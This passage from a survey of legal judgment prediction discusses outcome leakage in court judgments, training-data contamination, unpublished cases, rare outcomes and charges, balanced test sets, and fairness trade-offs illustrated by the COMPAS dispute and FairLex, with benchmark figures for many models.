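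The facts section of an inadmissibility decision almost always begins with a set sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and lawyer. Full judgments give that information in a separate procedure section, which the data set left out. Because the procedure section comes before the facts, the paragraph numbers in the facts start higher in full judgments. A model could often use these numbers to tell the two kinds of document apart, and so guess the label.

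The baseline model's macro-F1 fell from 81.2 to 51.2 when the researchers removed the paragraph numbers from the test cases only, but a model trained without the numbers scored 82.7. Inserting the word "represented" into the facts of a violation case could also flip the prediction.

To find less obvious cues, Santosh and colleagues trained small decision trees on individual words and phrases, removed the words the trees relied on, and repeated the process. An expert on the Strasbourg court then sorted the removed words into legally relevant ones and distractions. The researchers also treated the length of the text and the identity of the state as distractions. They then trained the main model to predict outcomes while making these distractions hard to recover from its internal representation of the text. In simplified form, the training minimised

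outcome error − λ₁ × (error in guessing the state) − λ₂ × (error in guessing the length) − λ₃ × (error in guessing the distracting words)

where each λ sets how strongly the model has to suppress that cue.

They checked the result against paragraphs that an expert had marked as relevant in 50 cases. If the expert had marked five paragraphs, they took the model's five most influential ones and counted the overlap. On the task of predicting which articles the court found violated, the overlap was 36.7% for random choice, 40.1% for the original model and 46.0% for the model with all the suppression. The macro-F1 for outcomes fell only slightly, from 58.8 to 58.1. The method therefore brought the model's focus somewhat closer to the expert's, but the expert had not marked more than half of the paragraphs the model relied on most.

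Whether the respondent state is a distraction depends on the purpose of the prediction. Santosh and colleagues argue that a judge would not base a finding of a violation on which state is the respondent. In their 2021 study, Medvedeva and colleagues kept this information because some states often violate particular rights, so knowing the state helps to forecast the decision. Both positions are reasonable, since an applicant estimating the chance of success has good reason to consider the state's record, but a court could not give that record as a reason for its decision.

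The formatting problem may also have inflated the 0.92 in the before-and-after comparison. Medvedeva and colleagues counted applications rejected on their merits at the admissibility stage as non-violations. Their hierarchical BERT read only the first eight paragraphs of facts, where the set sentence appears. Neither study tests this explanation.

### Leaking phrases in Employment Tribunal decisions

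Watson and colleagues could not compare tribunal decisions with the earlier claim and response forms, because researchers have little access to those forms. Instead, they looked for leakage in the published text and measured how much their models depended on that leakage.

They split 13,253 decisions into 33,158 claims. For each claim, the models received a few words about it and a case summary of about 80 tokens, written by an LLM that was prompted to leave out the outcome. An LLM also labelled the outcomes of the 32,030 training claims, while a human expert labelled the 1,128 test claims after reading the full judgments.

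Two law PhD students who specialised in employment law then read the same text the models would read. They predicted the outcome of each test claim and marked any text that revealed it. At least one of them marked such text in 289 claims, about a quarter of the test set, so the prompt had not kept all the outcomes out.

The best model had a macro-F1 of 0.623, compared with about 0.51 for the legal experts. DeepSeek scored 0.47 without examples and 0.54 with five. The best model was a linear classifier that counted three-word phrases, so superior legal reasoning is an unlikely explanation. It had learned from thousands of labelled claims, while the experts' instructions suggested spending about a minute and a half on each claim. Leakage also helped, as all but one of the trained classifiers did better on the claims marked as leaking. The exception used only single words, so it could not detect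 a phrase such as "judgment for claimant".

To measure the effect, the researchers used DeepSeek to search the classifier's 5,000 phrases for any that could reveal the outcome. It flagged 200, or 4%. They then ran three experiments, shown here with scores multiplied by 100.

| Version of the phrase classifier | Question it answers | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All phrases | – | 62.27 |
| Trained only on the 200 flagged phrases | Are these phrases enough to predict outcomes? | 56.07 |
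| Trained on all phrases, with the 200 masked in the test claims | Does the finished model depend on them? | 60.85 |
| Trained and tested with the 200 masked | Can a model do without them? | 61.62 |

A classifier given only the flagged phrases did better than the experts. Masking the phrases at test time lowered performance by 1.42 points, while masking them before training lowered it by only 0.65. Watson and colleagues conclude that models exploit leaking phrases when available but can otherwise use other information.

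This conclusion depends on the list of 200 phrases, which is shaky. A law professor and a law PhD candidate each judged a sample of 30 phrases without seeing DeepSeek's answers, and they agreed with each other on 73%. DeepSeek agreed with the PhD candidate on 67% and with the professor on 53%, little better than the 50% expected from tossing a coin on a yes-or-no question. The researchers argue that the list doesn't have to be perfect for their experiments, as long as many of its phrases are revealing.

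If the list includes harmless phrases, the score of 56.07 exaggerates what leakage alone can do. The researchers give "unauthorised deduction from" as an example of leakage, but it is also a normal way to describe a claim for unpaid wages, and a claimant could have written it on the first form. If the list misses phrases that do leak, the model trained without the 200 could still be using the missed ones, and the small drop of 0.65 would understate how much the text leaks. An accuracy of about 62% on 1,128 cases also has a standard error of about 1.4 points. A comparison on the same cases is more precise, but a difference of 0.65 is still too small to support much of a conclusion.

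Masking phrases also doesn't change which facts the judge chose to include. If a judge described a manager's warnings at length because the dismissal was fair, the summary will still mention the warnings. A stable score after retraining gives little reassurance either. The original Strasbourg model depended heavily on paragraph numbers, yet a new model did just as well without them, and it may have relied partly on other formatting cues instead. The score of 61.62 is good evidence that the 200 phrases are not essential, but it is not an estimate of how well the classifier would do with a claim form.

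### Starting from the evidence

In *Legal Fact Prediction*, Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024) try to replace the court's facts with predicted ones. Their data set has 657 Chinese civil cases of ten types, including leases, inheritance and unpaid wages. A model predicts whether the court supported each claim fully, partly or not at all.

The first step predicts the facts from the plaintiff's claims and the list of evidence. The second step predicts the judgment from the claims and the predicted facts, and in the experiments it used the evidence list too. The researchers compared this with predicting the judgment directly from the evidence and with predicting it from the facts that the court found. The table shows accuracy for the two best models, both from 2024, and the average for the four general-purpose models.

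| Model | Evidence only | Evidence and predicted facts | Facts found by the court |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.7% | 51.5% | 55.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.8% | 52.6% | 56.4% |
| Average of four models | 46.7% | 48.2% | 50.5% |

Always answering "fully supported" would be right for 38.7% of claims. On average, the LLMs scored less than four points higher with the court's own facts than with the evidence, and predicting the facts first recovered 38.5% of that difference. The gap is much smaller than in Strasbourg. One likely reason is that these LLMs were not trained on the court's labelled cases, so they had less chance to learn how its wording varies with the outcome.

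The evidence lists were not independent of the judgments either. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o extract them from published decisions, in which the court had already summarised each item and what the party meant it to prove. Legal experts also discarded decisions that described the evidence too vaguely, which helped reduce an initial 1,000 cases to 657. A party's real file would be longer and messier, so working without the court's facts may harm predictions more than the study suggests.

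When working from evidence, the models also tended to favour the party whose evidence came last. In cases with evidence from both sides, Claude 3.5 Sonnet predicted that the plaintiff would lose completely in 1.8% of cases when the plaintiff's evidence came last, and in 18.4% when the defendant's came last. Plaintiffs actually lost completely in 17.2% of these cases. The models also predicted too many complete wins for plaintiffs who had submitted many more items than the defendant, although ten weak receipts may prove less than one signed contract.

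### Test cases that a language model has already read

Masking phrases does not help if the judgment was in an LLM's training data. A sudden fall in scores on material from after the training cut-off, like GPT-4's on coding problems, is a strong sign that the model was trained on the earlier test material, but Kapoor and colleagues warn that a steady score does not rule this out. The developer may have added newer material later, for instance from users who pasted it into a chatbot.

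Watson and colleagues point out that an LLM may have been trained not only on the judgment but also on commentary about it or a later judgment that cites it. Their DeepSeek scores give little sign of memorisation, since the trained classifiers did better, but short summaries without the full judgment may have been too vague to trigger recall. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may also have been trained on the Chinese civil cases, which came from a public database.

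### Cases that never reach a published judgment

Published judgments leave out many disputes, because parties often settle first and many courts publish only some of their decisions. In 2020 the Strasbourg court dismissed 37,289 applications as inadmissible and gave judgment on 1,901. Single judges decide most inadmissible cases, and Santosh and colleagues note that these decisions are missing from the court's public database. A person deciding whether to apply needs to know the chance of getting past that stage, but a model trained on communicated cases cannot estimate it.

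Labels can also hide how a case ended. In the Employment Tribunal data, the "loss" category includes claims that the parties settled and claims that the claimant withdrew, even if the withdrawal was part of a settlement. A claimant who accepted £10,000 and dropped the case is labelled as having lost. Someone using the model to decide whether to sue might be put off by a predicted loss that was based on settled claims like this one.

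The effect is clearest in criminal courts. In China, prosecutors review each case before trial and drop those with weak evidence or no criminal liability. Courts have acquitted fewer than 0.1% of defendants in public prosecutions since 2010, so researchers who study judgments there predict charges and sentences, and hardly ever guilt. *The Cases LJP Never Sees* (Lu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark from the earlier stage, with 4,630 decisions by prosecutors from January 2014 to March 2026, covering 190 charges. A model has to choose between prosecution and three grounds for dropping the case: insufficient evidence, no criminal liability (because of self-defence, for example), and an offence that does not merit punishment.

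The researchers tested seven LLMs on these decisions. For comparison, they also had the models predict the charge in 4,000 cases from CAIL2018. The table gives macro-F1 scores for the five closed models, all from early 2026, and the average for all seven.

| Model | Charge, from court cases | Prosecution decision |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.7 | 72.2 |
| Qwen3.6 Max | 82.4 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81.0 | 64.1 |
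| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.4 | 60.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.1 | 54.0 |
| Average of seven models | 71.1 | 57.7 |

The models did worse when choosing among four possible answers than among about 200 charges. When they only had to decide whether to prosecute, they recognised cases for prosecution well, with an average F1 of about 90. For the grounds for dropping a case, the average F1 was 59 for insufficient evidence, 42 for no liability and 39 for offences not meriting punishment.

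Giving the models more room to reason, adding legal definitions and adding worked examples each helped some models and hurt others. Lu and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, with rewards for correct answers. When insufficient evidence was the right answer in 55% of the training cases, the model identified 91% of such cases in the benchmark, up from 24%. But it gave that answer far too often, and the share of those answers that were correct fell from 64% to 8%.

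The benchmark shows that success on tried cases is weak evidence that a model can recognise a case that should not go to trial. The size of the difference in performance is less certain, because charge prediction is a different task and CAIL2018 has been public for years, so the LLMs may have been trained on its answers. Lu and colleagues removed sentences that leaked the decision, such as a statement that the evidence was sufficient. But where the facts were too brief to support the prosecutors' decision, legal experts who knew that decision made small additions, which could have introduced new hints. Selection affects this data set too, because Chinese prosecutors publish decisions to drop a case far less often than decisions to prosecute.

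### Auditing judgments or using the docket

Watson and colleagues argue against discarding judgments as data, since little else is available. They propose auditing the texts by comparing scores on leaking and clean cases, inspecting the phrases with the most weight, and retraining without suspicious phrases. Santosh and colleagues add that researchers should report how well very simple models do, including one that uses only the length of the text.

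Medvedeva and McBride accept that judgments, though imperfect, can be useful for training a system, but they set a stricter rule for testing, which must use material that predates the decision. This seems the better rule for anyone who claims to forecast decisions. An audit can remove known cues and is worth doing, but the Strasbourg comparison shows that a model's advantage on final judgments can disappear on earlier documents. No one has yet shown that an audit would reveal this in advance. Audited judgments remain useful for studying how courts write about different outcomes, and for training where nothing better exists.

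Researchers can also avoid hindsight by using the docket, the court's running record of hearings and other steps in a case. Rosen and Culotta (2026), in *From Arraignment to Resolution*, collected 2,533 criminal cases with 19,459 proceedings from a mid-sized US city. Their model uses the clerk's notes of the proceedings so far, along with the charges, bond, prior record and demographic details, to predict which of 20 events will happen at the next proceeding, such as a guilty plea or a jail sentence. Notes written at earlier proceedings cannot reflect what happens later. The records also include some cases that never produce a judgment because prosecutors refused the charges.

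The model's micro-F1 was 0.57, against 0.18 for guessing according to how common each event is. An older kind of neural network did about as well, at 0.59. Rosen and Culotta acknowledge that these figures overstate how well the models would do in real use, because they told the models how many events would occur at each proceeding. Many of the events are also routine. Postponements are the most common, and predicting one does little to help a defendant who wants to know whether the case will end in prison.

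The model scored 0.57 at predicting how cases end when it had the full history before the last proceeding, while a simpler model that had only the information from the start scored 0.49. The researchers included every case with one of the rarer events, so the data do not have the court's normal mix, but the model was still weakest on those events, including findings of no probable cause for the charge. They used five-fold cross-validation instead of testing on later cases.

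## Errors on rare outcomes and rare charges

Rosen and Culotta's docket model did worst on the rarest events, and most judgment prediction systems share this weakness. In a trained classifier, it begins with the loss, the total penalty that training reduces:

loss = − (sum over all training cases of log(probability given to the correct outcome))

Suppose 9,800 of 10,000 training cases end in dismissal and 200 in success, so that dismissals make up 98% of the terms in the training loss. A classifier that ignores the facts and gives every case a 2% chance of success has an average loss of about 0.10 per case, compared with 0.69 for one that gives every case a 50% chance. Training can therefore remove most of the loss while the classifier still predicts dismissal for every case and has learned nothing about what distinguishes the successful ones.

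Rare outcomes also provide few examples. Hu, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Few-Shot Charge Prediction with Discriminative Legal Attributes*, counted the charges in a large set of Chinese criminal judgments. The ten most common, including theft and intentional injury, covered 78.1% of cases, while the 50 rarest covered less than 0.5%. Most of these rare charges, which researchers call few-shot charges, had only about ten cases each. If most of ten judgments about reselling relics come from one town, a classifier may learn to predict the charge from the town's name.

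A charge can also resemble a more common one. Hu and colleagues describe a defendant who broke into a company dormitory, took two phones, a wallet and a tablet, and attacked the victim when caught. Nearly all of these facts fit theft, but the attack makes the crime robbery.

Imbalance in a court's outcomes does not usually affect a prompted LLM's answers through this kind of loss, but the LLM can still miss rare outcomes.

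### Six outcomes in Ukrainian courts

*UA-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) tested 11 LLMs on 800 Ukrainian court decisions from 2024. The models were given the facts of each case and asked to predict one of six outcomes: granted, partly granted, denied, closed, guilty, or left without consideration (the court ends the case without ruling on the claim). The correct answer was "granted" in 61% of cases. Without examples in the prompt, the seven larger models had macro-F1 scores between 22.7 and 40.6.

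Of the seven models, Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3 had the highest accuracy and the lowest macro-F1. The table compares it with Amazon's Nova Pro and a program that always answers "granted". Dashes mark figures Ovcharov does not give.

| | Always "granted" | Nemotron Super 3 | Nova Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61% | 62.3% | – |
| Macro-F1 | 12.7 | 22.7 | 39.4 |
| "Granted" cases found | 100% | 97% | 62% |
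| "Guilty" cases found | 0% | 0% | 86% |
| "Denied" cases found | 0% | – | 43% |

Nemotron's accuracy comes almost entirely from the common outcome. About 488 of the 800 cases ended in "granted", and Nemotron predicted 97% of those correctly, or roughly 473. It got about 498 cases right in total, so it was right on only around 25 of the other 312.

Nemotron seems to have missed every guilty verdict because it had a default answer that the facts rarely changed, and probably not because the law was difficult. "Guilty" applies only to criminal cases, so a model could find every guilty verdict by recognising criminal cases and answering "guilty" each time. In another task of the benchmark, Nemotron sorted decisions into civil, criminal, commercial and administrative with 97.4% accuracy. The comparison is imperfect because that task used the text of the decision and not just the facts.

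A model's size was a poor guide to its score. Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model scored 31.4, only four points below the company's 675-billion-parameter model.

The outcome labels are a weak point, because Ovcharov extracted them with search patterns, and when Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled 50 of the cases independently, the two sets of labels agreed on 70%. Some of the disagreements may be Claude's mistakes, but if many are errors in the extracted labels, even a perfect model would score well below 100. Wrong labels affect small categories most, because a few "granted" cases wrongly placed in one can make up a large share of it. The sample had equal numbers of decisions from the four branches of the courts before filtering, so 61% is not the rate at which Ukrainian courts grant claims. The models date mostly from 2024 and 2025, and none comes from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

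### Rare and confusable charges in China

Predicting the charge in a Chinese criminal case involves far more possible answers. The CAIL2018 data set covers 202 charges, of which the ten most common account for 79.0% of cases and the ten rarest for 0.12%. In *CAIL2018*, Xiao, Zhong and colleagues (2018) trained three simple classifiers on about 1.7 million of the cases and tested them on 965,000 others. Macro-recall in the table is the share of each charge's cases that a classifier correctly identified, averaged over all charges.

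| Classifier | Accuracy | Macro-recall |
|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency SVM | 94.0% | 56.2% |
| FastText, a fast phrase-based classifier | 94.3% | 39.7% |
| Convolutional neural network | 97.6% | 21.4% |

Accuracy and macro-recall rank the classifiers in opposite orders. One classifier is right in 97.6% of cases but has a macro-recall of 21.4%, about what it would get if it recognised 43 charges perfectly and never recognised the other 159. Both scores are possible because the rare charges affect accuracy very little.

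Even these figures leave out the rarest crimes, because Xiao and colleagues removed charges with fewer than 30 cases, such as insulting the national flag. Some later studies removed far more. *Legal Syllogism Prompting* (2023) tested GPT-3 on 800 cases from eight charges. These charges were chosen because they were frequent and the model already did well on them, so the results don't show how well it does on others.

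To help a classifier predict few-shot charges, Hu and colleagues added legal attributes that rare and common charges share. Three master's students in criminal law chose ten, such as violence, death and the aim of making a profit. They then marked each of 149 charges "yes", "no" or "not applicable" for each attribute, which took less than ten hours. The classifier learned to predict the attributes and the charge together, so it could learn to recognise violence from thousands of common cases and apply that to a rare violent crime. The researchers report an improvement of more than 50% over earlier methods on few-shot charges. However, the ten attributes cannot distinguish every pair of charges. For example, illegally granting loans and illegally taking deposits from the public can have the same values on all ten.

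Xu, Wang and colleagues wanted a method that did not need experts. Their paper, *Distinguish Confusing Law Articles for Legal Judgment Prediction* (2020), uses bribery as its example. Articles 385 and 163 cover taking bribes, by state staff and company staff respectively, and Articles 389 and 164 cover offering bribes to those two groups. Deleting the words that 385 shares with 163 leaves little more than "state staff" in 385. Deleting the words that 389 shares with 164 also leaves "state staff" in 389, so an article on taking bribes now looks almost identical to one on offering them.

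Their system, LADAN, avoids this by working with numerical representations of the articles. It groups articles with similar wording and subtracts from each representation a learned estimate of what the article shares with its neighbours. For a new case, it predicts which group applies, then rereads the facts, giving more weight to words that distinguish the articles in that group.

LADAN did well on CAIL2018 but less well in a later test on other judgments. *AR-BENCH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well LADAN and two other systems trained on the larger version of CAIL2018 predicted charges in a separate collection of criminal judgments.

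| System | CAIL2018: accuracy | CAIL2018: macro-F1 | Other judgments: accuracy | Other judgments: macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopJudge (2018) | 85.5% | 32.2 | 91.6% | 29.6 |
| LADAN (2020) | 96.0% | 83.4 | 95.7% | 52.9 |
| NeurJudge (2021) | 89.1% | 58.4 | 89.6% | 81.3 |

LADAN's accuracy barely changed, but its macro-F1 fell by 30 points. Li and colleagues attribute the low macro-F1 scores to rare crimes with few training examples. That may be right for LADAN, but NeurJudge improved by almost 23 points on the same judgments, so rarity alone cannot explain the results. LADAN would make fewer errors for a court sorting all its cases, though a lawyer handling an unusual charge would probably do better with NeurJudge.

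Newer LLMs appear to have solved the problem of rare charges on *ChJGBench* (Hu, Kong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which models write the reasoning and ruling of a judgment. On 1,022 criminal cases, Grok-4, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 all scored between 0.973 and 0.977 for the charge. The benchmark included more rare charges than a random sample would, because the chance of selection depended largely on the square root of a charge's frequency. A charge 25 times as common as another was only about five times as likely to appear in that part of the sample.

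But the models also received the "background" section of each judgment, which summarises the prosecution's charges. Courts in China acquit almost nobody, so repeating those charges would usually give the right answer. The score also averages over defendants, not charges, so a model could fail on many rare charges and still score 0.97. In the tests by Lu and colleagues on CAIL2018, GPT-5.4 had a macro-F1 of 68.1 for charges. The two studies also differ in their cases and prompts, but the lower figure better reflects how the model handles rare charges.

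### Rejected claims at Strasbourg

Most systems that predict judgments of the European Court of Human Rights do not separate a rejected claim from a claim that nobody made. *On the Role of Negative Precedent in Legal Outcome Prediction* extracted the claims from each judgment and trained separate classifiers for upheld and rejected claims under 14 Convention articles. The best simple classifier for upheld claims reached a micro-F1 of 75.1, but the best for rejected claims reached 10.1, slightly below the 11.1 from random guessing.

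Rejections are rarer in these data overall, but that does not fully explain the errors on them. For Article 13, the right to an effective remedy, the training data contained more rejected claims (1,197) than upheld ones (1,031), yet the simple classifiers did not correctly identify any rejections under that article.

The researchers suspect that violations resemble one another more than rejections do. A judge can uphold a claim because it is like an earlier successful one, but rejecting it often requires finding what makes it different. The researchers did not test this directly, but they illustrate it with three family-life cases. In *Wetjen*, Germany had placed children in foster care because their religious parents caned them. The facts look much like those of *Shuruk*, which also involved religion and alleged abuse and in which the court found a violation. Legally, the case is closer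 to *Süss*, in which Germany stopped a father's visits because the parents quarrelled, and the court found no violation. The court also found no violation in *Wetjen*, but the best simple classifiers got that outcome wrong.

A better method follows the order of events in court. It estimates the chance that a lawyer would raise an article, then the chance that the court would find a violation if the lawyer did:

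P(rejected) = P(claimed) × (1 − P(violated, if claimed))

If those chances are 80% and 30%, the model gives a 24% chance of a violation, a 56% chance of a rejection and a 20% chance that nobody raises the article. This model predicted *Wetjen* correctly and raised the score on rejected claims to 24.0, with almost no loss on upheld ones (74.8). In a second data set that records only the main claims, the best score on rejections rose from 1.8 to 14.8. The researchers attribute the gains to the model's structure, which benefits from claims being easy to predict, and not to a better grasp of law. The model would still be little help to an applicant who wants to know which complaints will fail.

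### Precision on balanced test sets

Many researchers handle imbalance by testing on equal numbers of each outcome. This gives them enough rare cases to measure recall, but it changes the meaning of precision. For example, a hypothetical model for an outcome that occurs in 2% of cases might find 90% of those cases and raise a false alarm in 5% of the others.

| 10,000 test cases | The court's own mix | Balanced test set |
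|---|---|---|
| Cases with the outcome | 200 | 5,000 |
| Correctly flagged | 180 | 4,500 |
| Wrongly flagged | 490 | 250 |
| Precision | 27% | 95% |
| F1 for the outcome | 0.41 | 0.92 |

The model is the same in both columns. In the court's own mix it flags 670 cases, and nearly three in four of those flags are wrong, because 5% of a very large group is more than 90% of a very small one. In general:

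precision = (rate × recall) / (rate × recall + (1 − rate) × false-alarm rate)

where "rate" is how often the outcome occurs in the cases under test. F1 depends on precision, so a macro-F1 from a balanced test set does not carry over to a court either.

In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained an LLM to search laws and past cases before predicting a charge. They sampled evenly across charges to build test sets of 1,000 cases from CAIL2018 and 2,000 from CMDL, a collection of cases with several defendants. Their system chose the right charge in 79.4% of the CAIL2018 cases, with a macro-F1 of 71.9. Both figures are fair for comparing methods on these test sets, but accuracy in a real court could well be higher, because common charges are usually easier to predict and would make up most of the cases.

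For rare charges, the scores are probably too favourable. Among 100,000 real cases, there might be 20,000 thefts and ten cases of some rare crime. A system that finds all ten but gives the same label to one theft in a thousand would mislabel 20 thefts, so only a third of the cases with that label would be correct. This error would almost never show up in a test set with ten cases of each crime. Yang and colleagues also have fewer than ten CAIL2018 test cases per charge on average, so the score for any one charge is very uncertain.

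Researchers could keep balanced test sets and still give useful figures for a court, but they would have to publish how often the system gave each possible answer for each true charge. Anyone who knew how common the charges were in that court could then estimate the system's precision there. Estimating very small false-alarm rates, however, would take many more cases of the common charges.

### What the remedies gain and lose

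Over-sampling and loss weighting, the two methods tried on the Swiss appeals, have similar effects. Showing the model a rare case ten times during training is roughly equivalent to multiplying the penalty for getting it wrong by ten. Both methods make the model predict the rare answer more often, so it finds more of the rare cases but also raises more false alarms. Neither adds information about what a rare case looks like, and a model trained repeatedly on the same few judgments may memorise them.

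The over-sampled Swiss models showed this trade-off, beating the majority baseline on macro-F1 but not on accuracy. Loss weighting was unreliable. The trade-off was much sharper in the small model that Lu and colleagues trained on prosecutors' decisions. It found most cases of insufficient evidence, but most of the cases it flagged were false alarms.

Changing the mix of training cases also distorts a model's confidence. Suppose a model trained on equal numbers of two outcomes gives a case a 90% chance of the rarer one, or odds of 9 to 1, and that this figure is accurate for the balanced data. If the rarer outcome occurs in 2% of actual cases, correcting the estimate means multiplying the odds by 0.02/0.98, which lowers the chance to about 16%.

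Retrieving precedents adds information by letting the model read similar cases before it answers. Yang and colleagues compared several retrieval methods, all using the small LLM Qwen3-8B, with a BERT classifier that retrieves nothing. The scores are macro-F1 for charge prediction on the balanced test sets.

| Method | CAIL2018 | CMDL |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, trained on labelled cases | 68.7 | 80.1 |
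| Qwen3-8B alone | 34.6 | 78.3 |
| With general legal search | 35.3 | 79.7 |
| With PLJP (candidate charges from trained models, plus precedents) | 59.9 | 71.5 |
| With GLARE (reasoning from similar cases with confusable charges) | 68.2 | 83.0 |
| LegalEvolver | 71.9 | 85.1 |

General search made little difference. PLJP raised the score by 25 points on CAIL2018 but lowered it by almost seven on CMDL, perhaps because a precedent that fits one defendant can lead the model to a wrong prediction about another. The gain on CAIL2018 may come more from the trained models that propose the charges than from the precedents.

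Yang and colleagues found that poor search queries caused many of the failures. In one example, a man borrows someone's phone and runs off with it. Searching for the elements of fraud presupposes that the crime was fraud. A better query is whether the victim meant to hand over the property, which separates fraud from theft. LegalEvolver's training rewards queries of the second kind, but most of its advantage over the untrained model came from earlier fine-tuning on the LLM's own successful attempts. That fine-tuning had already brought the CAIL2018 score to 68.5, about the same as BERT's.

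Adding examples to the prompt is the easiest remedy, but its effect is hard to predict. In the Ukrainian benchmark, Ovcharov gave each model three solved cases, too few to cover all six outcomes. The table shows macro-F1 for the seven larger models.

| Model | No examples | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40.6 | 36.6 |
| Nova Pro | 39.4 | 43.8 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 35.4 | 39.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 34.7 | 34.3 |
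| Llama 4 Maverick | 32.5 | 38.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| Nemotron Super 3 | 22.7 | 26.9 |

When given examples, four models improved and three got worse, including the one that had been best without them. Changing the language of the instructions had effects of a similar size. With an English prompt instead of a Ukrainian one, Nova Pro lost 5.3 points and Nemotron gained 5.8.

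## Comparing error rates between groups of cases

A system may also make more mistakes for some groups of people than for others. Researchers usually check for this by running a trained model on past cases, grouping the cases by region, language, sex, age or respondent state, and comparing the error rates. This design is observational, meaning that the researchers don't alter the cases, so the groups may differ in many ways besides the one under study.

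### Equal accuracy, equal false-positive rates and equal precision

When a model labels defendants as likely or unlikely to reoffend, a false positive is a defendant labelled "likely" who does not reoffend. A group's base rate is the share of its members who reoffend.

| Definition of fairness | What must match between groups | What it means to the people involved |
|---|---|---|
| Equal accuracy | The share of all defendants with a correct label | Neither group gets more wrong labels, but one group's errors may mostly be needless detentions and the other's mostly mistaken releases |
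| Equal false-positive rates | The share labelled "likely" among those who do not reoffend | A defendant who would not reoffend runs the same risk of a harmful label in either group |
| Equal precision | The share who reoffend among those labelled "likely" | A judge can give the label the same weight for either group |

For someone deciding whether to sue, a false positive is a predicted win that ends in a loss. Equal false-positive rates in two regions would mean that people with losing claims are equally likely to be told they will win. Equal precision would mean that a predicted win is equally likely to be correct in both regions.

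Three related definitions are common. Equalized odds requires equal false-positive rates and equal miss rates (the share of actual reoffenders labelled "unlikely") across groups. Calibration between groups requires each risk score to correspond to the same probability of reoffending in every group. Demographic parity requires the same share of each group to get the positive label, whether or not the labels are correct. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that even a model that makes no mistakes fails demographic parity if the groups' base rates differ.

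### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict between these definitions became widely known through COMPAS, a commercial program that scores US defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016), journalists at the news organisation ProPublica compared scores from Broward County, Florida, with what the defendants later did. Among defendants rated as higher risk, 59% of white defendants and 63% of Black defendants went on to reoffend, so the program's precision was similar for both groups. But its error rates differed between them. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as lower risk.

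Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that equal precision was the right test and that the program passed it. ProPublica answered that this test suits the judges who use the scores, but that a defendant wrongly classed as a future criminal would see the matter very differently.

Both sides had described the program correctly. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the measures are tied together:

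FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false-positive rate, p the base rate, PPV the precision and FNR the miss rate. The formula rearranges the earlier one that showed how precision falls when an outcome is rare. With a precision of 0.7, for example, there are three wrong flags for every seven correct ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the number of people who do not reoffend gives the false-positive rate.

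The table applies the formula to two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.7 and a miss rate of 0.3 in both.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 350 | 210 |
| Wrongly flagged | 150 | 90 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 12.9% |
| Accuracy | 70% | 82% |

Someone who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get a harmful label in the group with the higher base rate. If the designers instead set the false-positive rate at 20% in both groups and kept the miss rate at 30%, precision would be 78% in one group and 60% in the other. When base rates differ, no imperfect model can have the same false-positive rate, miss rate and precision in both groups.

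In Chouldechova's data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so with equal precision for both groups, the false-positive and miss rates could not both be equal. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) later found that a mistake in how the journalists built their data set had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting the mistake changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false-positive and miss rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

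*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) simulated a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap in error rates remained at every cut-off for "high risk". Using a different cut-off for each group can equalise the error rates, but then two people with the same score may be treated differently because of their group. The book suggests choosing a definition of fairness to suit the decision. For detention, it gives priority to equal false-positive rates, because each false positive is a person detained who would not have offended.

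Many validation studies have made this choice without discussing it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, notes that studies of pretrial risk tools mostly check equal precision. Those studies' finding that the tools work about equally well across racial groups therefore does not address ProPublica's complaint. The same arithmetic applies to predicted judgments wherever success rates differ between groups, as they do between Swiss cantons.

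### FairLex

*FairLex*, by Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues (2022), is the broadest comparison for legal text. They trained small BERT-type models on four data sets and calculated macro-F1 separately for each group. They define fairness as a similar score for every group, which is closest to equal accuracy. The table shows the best and worst groups under standard training.

| Data set and task | Grouped by | Best group | Worst group |
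|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights, 11,000 cases: which articles the state violated | Respondent state | Central and Eastern Europe, 70.2 | All others, 48.7 |
| | Applicant's sex | Women, 60.6 | Men, 54.4 |
| | Applicant's age | Over 35 and up to 65, 59.7 | 35 or under, 46.2 |
| US Supreme Court, 9,262 cases: which of 14 areas of law the case concerns | Type of respondent | Organisations, 81.1 | Individuals, 74.9 |
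| | Direction of the decision | Conservative, 80.8 | Liberal, 76.2 |
| Swiss Federal Supreme Court, 85,000 cases: appeal upheld or dismissed | Language | French, 70.6 | Italian, 65.2 |
| | Area of law | Penal, 83.4 | Public, 56.9 |
| | Region | Eastern Switzerland, 73.6 | Federal bodies, 63.9 |
| Chinese criminal courts, about 100,000 cases: prison term in six bands | Defendant's sex | Men, 60.3 | Women, 60.1 |
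| | Region | Beijing, 66.8 | Sichuan, 56.4 |

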